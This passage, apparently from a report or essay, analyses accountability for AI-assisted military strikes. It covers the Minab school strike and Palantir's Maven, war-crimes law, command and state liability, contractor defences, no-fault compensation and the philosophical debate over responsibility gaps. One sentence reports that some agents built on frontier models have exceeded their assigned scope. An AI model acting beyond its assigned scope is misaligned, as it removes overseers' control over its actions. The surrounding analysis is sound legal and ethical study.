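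The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months by September. The Pentagon still called it ongoing in October, when Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon appears not to have released a public version since. A House bill would require it to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the department could postpone that deadline by keeping the investigation open.

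In September the UN mission published its finding that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. A criminal court would apply a higher standard, and CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

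Outsiders can study missile fragments and satellite images, but they need American cooperation to examine Maven's logs, the target file or the time officers spent on it. Some secrecy is justified, because logs can show an enemy what a sensor detects. But an armed force can disclose a good deal when it wants to. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the US Army briefed at least three of the families on a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several relatives still complained of a lack of accountability. The families in Minab have not even had a public admission of responsibility. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons test reports, which will also make it harder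 for outsiders to compare accidents with test results.

### War crimes and intent

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) explains that an attack can violate the law of war without being a war crime. The United States holds that an attacker satisfies the duty of distinction if she reasonably believes, in good faith, that the target is a military objective. But attackers also have a separate duty to verify targets. According to Just Security, that duty is difficult to reconcile with using years-old data on a fixed building when commercial satellite images showed its new purpose.

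To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. An officer who honestly mistakes a school for a naval base intends to hit the building but does not intend to attack a civilian object. According to Just Security, the error at Minab falls well short of this test on the facts reported so far.

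The UN mission applied a wider standard, under which acting "wilfully" includes acting recklessly. According to the passages in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it found that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack and had acted wilfully. In the mission's view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object and attacked anyway.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) concludes from the decisions of international tribunals that it can be, but only in limited conditions. *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (Opinio Juris, 2020) argues that a recklessness test would criminalise almost every accidental civilian death, because nearly every attacker accepts some possibility of error. This objection is much weaker if recklessness means taking an unjustified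 risk, because a commander who has checked a target carefully may have been justified in attacking it. Bo argues that failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness.

The mission attributed recklessness to the United States, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless. The analyst who noticed the changes, the staff who maintained the database and the officers who approved the strike may each have known only some of the facts.

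A commander may know that her drone makes a wrongful attack in 1 per cent of engagements but cannot predict which ones because its network is opaque. Over 100 engagements, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 63 per cent if errors are independent. A court might find the risk too small for recklessness if it examined each attack separately, but not if it considered the whole campaign. The prosecutor's case is much stronger if the commander had read a warning that the drone mistakes buses for armoured vehicles and then sent it to a road full of buses, and proving that she had read the warning does not require understanding the network.

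The International Criminal Court is unlikely to try anyone over Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran had joined it when the war began. American prosecutors could use the federal war crimes statute, but it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

### What a commander should have known

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or "should have known" that they were committing or about to commit those crimes, and she did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security gives a test that is harder to meet, requiring that the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute uses that wording for civilian superiors.

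Even under the looser test, one of the commander's subordinates must have committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, so if no soldier acted with criminal intent, there may be no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. Some lawyers would treat the weapon like a subordinate, but criminal courts interpret their statutes narrowly and would probably reject this.

If a subordinate has committed a crime, the AI system's opacity does not necessarily protect the commander. She can be held responsible without knowing why the network mistakes buses for armoured vehicles, if test reports or records of near misses show that it does. But if the supplier hid those reports, or nobody ever tested the drone near buses, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she should have known. At Minab, much would depend on whether anyone had a duty to search the separate system that held the analyst's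 note.

### When the state is responsible

A state is legally responsible for the acts of its armed forces. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations, but does not have to identify a guilty officer. An attack by an autonomous weapon is still the state's act if the state's forces launched the weapon. A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation, which can include compensation.

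The United States maintains that an attacker who makes a reasonable mistake does not breach the duty of distinction. If that is right, the network's opacity matters again, because the government can argue that nobody could have foreseen that it would attack a bus. To rebut this, the claimant needs test results and logs that the government holds.

She also needs a court that can hear the case. Foreign states are generally immune in national courts for what their forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought several cases there under a 1955 treaty with the United States, but the American withdrawal from the treaty took effect in 2019. Political settlements are still possible. After Iran brought a case over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the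 victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

### Military discipline

Just Security considers the American offence of dereliction of duty a more realistic charge for Minab. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

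Prosecution under Article 92 works best when the duty is specific. If an order required an officer to compare every target with an image less than 30 days old, investigators could check whether she did so, even if they couldn't tell why the system recommended the target. If her orders only told her to exercise appropriate judgment, she could argue that relying on Maven was normal practice. Just Security says that Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it may not apply to a civilian analyst or a contractor.

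Past cases have usually ended without a criminal trial. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) recounts how an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which the US commander there called a mistake. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. Discipline can also be unfair if it falls on the last officer to approve a strike but not on the people who cut her staff or set an impossible pace. Lawfare argues that the Minab investigation should consider whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm teams helped make the attack possible.

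### Claims against the manufacturer

People injured by a defective product can usually sue the company that made it, but American law gives military contractors a strong defence, which the Supreme Court set out in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

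The first condition is hard to apply to neural networks. An army might specify that a drone must recognise 95 per cent of armoured vehicles, but nobody specifies the weights or decides that long, high-sided vehicles should count as armoured. A claimant could argue that the government never approved the feature that caused the death, and the company could reply that the government had approved the training data, the tests and the known error rate.

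The duty to warn covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so it may give companies a reason not to look for them. A developer that tests its network near buses and finds a fault must disclose it or risk losing the defence, while one that never runs the test has nothing to disclose. The Pentagon could close this gap by requiring thorough testing in the contract.

Foreign civilians face another obstacle, because Congress has not allowed people to sue the US government over combat in wartime. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the government and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, deciding that the same policy protected the manufacturers.

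A claim against Palantir over Minab would also need evidence of a defect in Maven. People familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, although users often form their own understanding of what such software does. No public finding shows that Palantir promised to detect stale data.

### Crootof's proposal for payment without proof of fault

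The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). She argues that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be criminally liable. Domestic law already deals with accidents by separating crimes from torts, which are wrongs whose victims can claim compensation. Crootof would make states pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody is proved to be at fault. In a later article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks and from any kind of weapon.

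Opacity would matter much less under such a rule. The family of a child on the bus would have to show that the state's drone killed her, but not why the network selected the bus. The state would also have a financial reason to reduce errors. Suppose a force makes 5,000 attacks a year, of which 1 per cent are wrongful, and each wrongful attack kills two civilians. At $300,000 for each of the 100 deaths, the state would pay $30 million a year. Better testing that halved the error rate would save 50 lives and $15 million a year.

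One weakness of the proposal is that $15 million is very little to a large military power, which might treat the payments as a routine cost and carry on as before. Higher payments would give a government a stronger incentive to change its conduct, but also a stronger reason to reject the scheme, which would require states' consent. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, a force could also send soldiers instead, even where they would kill more civilians. Crootof's wider version avoids this by covering both.

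It may also be hard to prove who caused a death when several armies are bombing the same town. An enemy might place its forces among civilians to make attacks more expensive, though it can already do so to make them politically damaging to the attacker. Money cannot make up for a child's death, but families now often receive little or nothing. After Kunduz, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed.

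If a state can pay compensation without proof of fault, it might pay quickly and never examine the system's logs. The state should therefore also have a duty to investigate the cause, because every other copy of the software may have the same defect. Prosecutors could still bring criminal charges for deliberate or reckless killing. Payment would not settle whether anyone deserves moral blame.

### How a finding should change permission to use the system

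An armed force should not wait for a verdict before restricting a system, because a verdict requires proof against a person, while a commander needs only good reason to doubt that the system is fit for its next mission. Under a licensing scheme like the one proposed for the drone, the response would depend on what caused the killing.

| Finding | Immediate restriction | Evidence needed to lift it |
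|---|---|---|
| The network mistakes buses for armoured vehicles | No drone with that version flies where buses are likely | Trials of the repaired version among many buses |
| The target database was out of date | No strike on a fixed target without a recent image | A random audit of entries and a test of the new checks |
| An operator entered the wrong search area | The unit stops using the drone until it has retrained | Exercises with the new procedure or a clearer screen |
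| Investigators cannot find the cause | The drone returns to close supervision in its safest tested conditions | New trials in conditions like those of the accident |

These restrictions must reach every unit that uses the same software or data, which requires someone to monitor systems after deployment. GAO found that some Pentagon projects could not confirm such monitoring.

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many the functions missed. Testers could plant 100 entries known to be outdated among several thousand sound ones, then count how many of the 100 Maven flags and how many false alarms it raises.

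Central Command could also check a random sample of the entries, but even if all 299 entries in a sample were current, a list of 1,000 targets might still contain nine or ten that are out of date. Officers would still need to look at a recent image before each strike, and they may be less inclined to do so once they know that Maven checks for stale data.

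## Who can be blamed when no one could foresee the error

A state can compensate a victim's family without deciding who, if anyone, did wrong. The family may still want to know who deserves the blame, and before officers use an opaque system, they want to know what they will have to answer for. Some philosophers argue that when such a system kills the wrong person, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

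### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from the title of Matthias (2004), which uses mostly civilian examples. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody in the building told it to ignore him.

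Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for fighters. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Combined, the two papers support the following argument:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a death only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
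2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over whether a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets will do wrongful harm.
3. The weapon is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. So when it kills wrongly, nobody is responsible.
5. An army may use a weapon only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
6. So armies should not use such weapons.

Only Sparrow reaches the last conclusion. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, and wants another moral and legal way to deal with the gap. Sparrow defends premise 5 by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats the dead like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

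Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it seems to. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails only when a weapon really makes its own choices. The hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles does not learn during a mission and has no aims of its own, so if it hits a school bus, it has misclassified an image. By Sparrow's reasoning, its commander may be as responsible as the artillery officer. Agents built on frontier models come closer to his imagined aircraft, since some have already exceeded their assigned scope.

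### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects premise 2. He grants that a commander does not control a weapon's particular attacks, but argues that she controls the risk of harm. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all similar situations, it would occur if she gave a certain order and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she sends the drone to search a valley. She does not control whether it hits one particular lorry, because in a similar situation the same order might have led it to another vehicle or to none. But she does control whether anyone in the valley risks being attacked by the drone.

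Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Since the killer is malicious and the commander is not, Himmelreich adds a case without malice. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. Even if the decision was right, the head of the team has to explain it and perhaps apologise for the harm. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which does not always mean deserving blame.

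The commander can also foresee that some attacks will go wrong, and tests let her estimate roughly how many. If she sends out 300 drones with an error rate of 1 per cent, she should expect about three wrongful engagements, although she cannot know which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a single case. But an artillery officer is responsible for where a shell lands, even without a guarantee about that shell.

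Himmelreich's reply refutes premise 2, but it proves only that the commander is answerable for taking a risk. A depot manager who sends out a bus also controls whether there is a risk of a crash. Whether either deserves blame depends on how large the risk was, what they knew and what else they could have done.

If the drone has flown only in the desert, its commander cannot know how large the risk is over farmland. This does not excuse her, because she knows she lacks this information and needs a very good reason to risk other people's lives without it.

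### Responsibility accepted in advance

Before using the weapon, an armed force could also require someone to accept responsibility even for outcomes that nobody intended or foresaw. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) discusses a proposal of this kind by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who call it a "moral gambit". They would allow it for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones.

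Armed forces already assign some responsibility in advance. A US Army regulation that Himmelreich quotes makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". In *The Devil You Know*, Clark and McLemore (2019) give the example of American minefields in South Korea, which soldiers mark and monitor closely. If a mine injures the wrong person, the army can identify who was in charge. Clark and McLemore, both US Navy officers, want equally clear accountability for AI weapons.

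Accepting responsibility doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy. If an officer signed a paper taking the blame for next year's earthquakes, nobody could justly blame her for one. Accepting responsibility for a weapon means more if she has seen its test results, can restrict its missions and can refuse it without losing her career.

Holding officers responsible for every error may also backfire, because it gives them a reason to hide errors as well as to demand better tests. Chomanski argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how armed forces assign responsibility in practice and to the incentives their commanders face.

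Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and looks for those responsible in the chain of command. Several people can then be responsible for the same death, each for a different decision. But each person's share may be very small. For example, a tester might leave buses out of the trials because nobody asked for them, an official might assume that the trials included them, and a commander might rely on the official's approval. These minor oversights could together lead to the deaths of a busload of children.

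Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, considers collective responsibility and the design of institutions, which suits an error no one could foresee better than a search for one culprit. He would still prohibit weapons that operate with a human off the loop, but would accept some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

### Deaths for which nobody deserves blame

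War caused deaths that were nobody's fault long before AI. For example, a shell with a flaw that no inspection could have found may fall on a house. Sparrow concedes that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for a death in war, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

In a hypothetical comparison, soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 30 are wrongful, and someone is at fault in 20 of the 30. An autonomous weapon also carries out 1,000 attacks, of which eight are wrongful, and someone is at fault in one. Sparrow's condition rules out the weapon because no one is at fault in most of its wrongful attacks. The condition allows the soldiers, although they carry out more wrongful attacks (30 against eight) and more for which no one is at fault (ten against seven). It is hard to see why civilians should face the greater danger so that their relatives are more likely to have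 someone to blame.

Sparrow could reply that the figures would get worse over time. He warns that if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, the effect on how armies fight would be disastrous. An army that grew used to killing without anyone being held responsible might well become careless. This risk is a good reason to make armies investigate and explain every wrongful attack, but a weaker reason to ban a weapon that carries out fewer wrongful attacks.

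The two sides also use the word "responsible" differently. Sparrow considers a person morally responsible if it is appropriate to blame or praise them. Himmelreich and Simpson allow that someone can be responsible for a death without deserving blame. Simpson calls this a blameworthiness gap. Someone would still owe the dead person's relatives an explanation, even though nobody deserved blame for the death.

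Even when nobody foresaw an error on the day, somebody may have been at fault earlier. Himmelreich describes "tracing" theories, under which a person can be responsible for an outcome beyond her control if it resulted from something she did control. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel controls nothing while asleep, but he did control whether to set off exhausted. Under these theories, an official who cancelled the trials that would have revealed a fault can likewise be responsible for the errors it causes.

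### Simpson's argument about authorised systems

Simpson's argument concerns decision-support systems, where a person has the final say. His first example, about speed, is a future version of the Phalanx guns that protect ships from missiles. It has to engage 1,000 targets within five seconds, at a range of 500 metres or less, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop, but the weapon spends an average of five milliseconds on each target. If she needs a quarter of a second to notice a mistake and let go, it will engage another 50 targets.

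Simpson highly doubts that the operator who presses the button is responsible for the AI system's strikes in a way that would make her liable for the mistakes. He says it would be exploitative to give her this role so that she, rather than the armed force, takes the legal liability. Her one real decision is whether to press the button at all, and she would deserve blame if she pressed it after seeing a friendly helicopter among the targets.

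In Simpson's view, even an hour to think may do little to help a commander assess a surprising recommendation from an AI system. The recommendation contradicts accepted military principles, so she cannot use them to judge it, and the system's reasons may be hidden from her. She can rely only on how reliable its recommendations are in general. The people who developed, bought and approved the system were mainly responsible for establishing that reliability. If she uses it as instructed and the result is terrible, she is not to blame, and those who authorised the system and regulate its use are mainly responsible.

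The people who authorise an autonomous weapon may not deserve blame for an error that no one could foresee. Under the principle of wide proportionality, it can be permissible to put innocent people at risk if the expected good effects are important enough. For autonomous weapons, Simpson also requires that the risk to civilians be low, a condition he set out with Müller. If a system meets these conditions and still kills the wrong person, the people who authorised it are responsible, but nobody is blameworthy.

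Simpson considers an objection from medicine, where some patients may prefer a treatment they can understand and discuss with their doctor, even if an opaque program would choose a better one. He answers that patients are free to make this choice because they bear the risk themselves. A commander who rejected a better plan because she could not understand it would be risking her soldiers' lives.

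The weakest step is the claim that she has only the system's general reliability to go on. Suppose 95 per cent of its strike recommendations are right. It recommends hitting a barn, and a patrol then reports children inside. Patrols make such reports in 80 per cent of cases where the target is wrong and in 2 per cent of cases where it is right. The probability that this recommendation is wrong is now

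(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68%

The commander can reach this conclusion without knowing anything about the system's reasons, provided the system had not already used the report. If she ignores the patrol, she deserves blame for the children's deaths. Simpson's argument works only when the commander has no useful evidence of her own.

He also argues that authorising a system removes the commander's blame for recommendations that surprise no one. This goes too far, because she can judge an ordinary recommendation from her own training. If the system selects a building with a red cross on its roof, an official's approval of the system does not excuse her for attacking it.

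The rule would also affect how the officer behaves. The officials who approved the system are responsible if she follows it and civilians die, but she alone is responsible if she overrules it and her soldiers die. Simpson notes that she could defend her judgment by citing accepted military principles, but that this defence will sound weaker as the system's record improves. Officers will learn to obey the system unless the army excuses them for reasonably overruling it as readily as it does for following it.

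### Credit for success

Simpson accepts that a commander who escapes blame for following an authorised system also loses the praise when the system succeeds. Armies have long praised commanders such as Napoleon and Nelson for their instinctive grasp of battle. Once most decisions come from AI, he expects a "post-heroic era", in which soldiers at the front still need courage but senior commanders have much less to be praised for.

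If a colonel follows a system's recommendation to send a tank into narrow streets and captures the town, she deserves little credit for the idea. She may deserve a good deal for recognising that the town resembled the places where the army had tested the system, or for rejecting a bad recommendation the week before. She could also deserve blame for getting these decisions wrong. An army is inconsistent if it gives her a medal for capturing the town but blames the software for destroying a school.

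### When the nearest person takes the blame

Simpson argues that blame should move up to those who authorise a system, but in practice it often falls on the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. An indicator had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close.

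After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an army board recommended reprimanding an officer. This may be a military example, although the board found that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor.

Operators are easy to blame partly because their actions are easy to find. The log shows who approved a strike and exactly when, but an official's decision to leave buses out of the system's trials may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting two years earlier. If an army wants to blame the right people, it has to record officials' decisions as carefully as operators' actions.

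Investigators can also test whether the operator did worse than others would have. They could mix the recording of her screen with recordings of ordinary cases and show them to 20 trained operators, giving them the same time limit and not telling them what happened. If 18 of them approve the strike, her decision was normal and the fault probably lies in the design of the task. If only two approve it, she may have been careless.

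### Whether the system itself could answer

Premise 3 is that nobody can punish a machine. An army could lock up, damage or destroy a robot, but Sparrow argues that this counts as punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that people can take seriously. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow adds that if a machine could suffer like this, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare soldiers. He believes that machines will never be able to suffer this way, but nobody has proved it.

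Matthias writes that calling someone responsible can also mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. A frontier model may seem to meet this test because it can produce an explanation and an apology within seconds. But the explanation may not match what caused the output, and if the model's weights stay the same, it may make the same mistake the next day. An officer who apologises can remember what she did, take more care and resign her command.

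Retraining or withdrawing an AI system can serve some of the purposes of punishment. Retraining may stop the error in every copy at once, although the new network needs fresh tests. Withdrawing the system stops the error immediately, but troops lose whatever protection it gave them. Neither measure condemns anyone or does much to deter officials from approving another system too early. Both also fail as punishment when a drone destroys itself in its attack, because the army can only retrain or withdraw other copies, which have killed nobody.

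Clark and McLemore give an example of restricting a weapon's autonomy. After the last Patriot shootdown of 2003, commanders ordered crews to fire only manually, and the friendly-fire incidents stopped. But the batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, so this is weak evidence that the crews had become better at judging targets. Clark and McLemore also doubt that commanders could have made the change against a more dangerous enemy.

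*On the moral responsibility of military robots* (Hellström, 2012) predicts that people will blame robots more as the robots become more autonomous and learn more. Even if such blame makes no sense, it could help the people who built and used a weapon avoid questions.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. He uses this to show how hard it is to find anyone responsible, but the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting children under 15 and using them to fight. The judges did not have to decide whether he controlled each shot the children fired. An officer who sends a machine into battle can likewise be responsible for that decision, even if neither she nor the machine is responsible for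 a particular shot.

### One strike under each view

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system identifies a fruit-packing shed as a hidden enemy headquarters and recommends a night strike. A colonel's staff consider the shed unimportant, but 97 per cent of the system's recommendations were right in trials, and the colonel follows this one. A captain then has 15 seconds to approve the strike and no other information to check the recommendation against. The missile kills 14 seasonal workers asleep inside. Investigators later find that the network, which nobody had tested at harvest time, had mistaken the shed's cooling units and night-time lorries for the generators and vehicles of a headquarters.

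| View | Who is responsible | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if the error was beyond everyone's control | Nobody |
| Sparrow | The colonel, if the system is merely unpredictable; nobody, if it truly makes its own choices | The same answer, since he links responsibility to blame |
| Himmelreich | The colonel, for taking the risk | The colonel, if she was reckless or negligent |
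| Responsibility accepted in advance | Whoever accepted it | Not settled by acceptance alone |
| Schulzke | People along the chain of command | Depends on what each of them did |
| Simpson | Mainly those who authorised the system | Possibly nobody, if the risk was proportionate |
| Elish | Often people with more control than the captain | In practice, the captain may take the blame without deserving it |

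Small changes to the facts would remove much of this disagreement. If a tester had asked for trials at harvest time and a general had refused in order to save three weeks, the general would deserve much of the blame. If a farmer had warned the army about the workers and the message had reached the colonel, the colonel would deserve much of the blame. The captain would be at fault only if she had enough time and information to stop the strike.

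Even without these changes, someone could probably have foreseen the error. Harvests come every year, and a careful tester would have asked what changes in farming country between spring and autumn. The officials who approved the system for year-round use should have noticed that the trials covered only part of the year. The colonel is also answerable for the strike, because she accepted a recommendation that her staff could not understand.

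If a thorough inquiry found nobody at fault, someone would still have to explain the deaths to the workers' families. It should be someone who, unlike the captain who approved the strike, is senior enough to suspend the system's use in farming areas until engineers have tested it there during a harvest.
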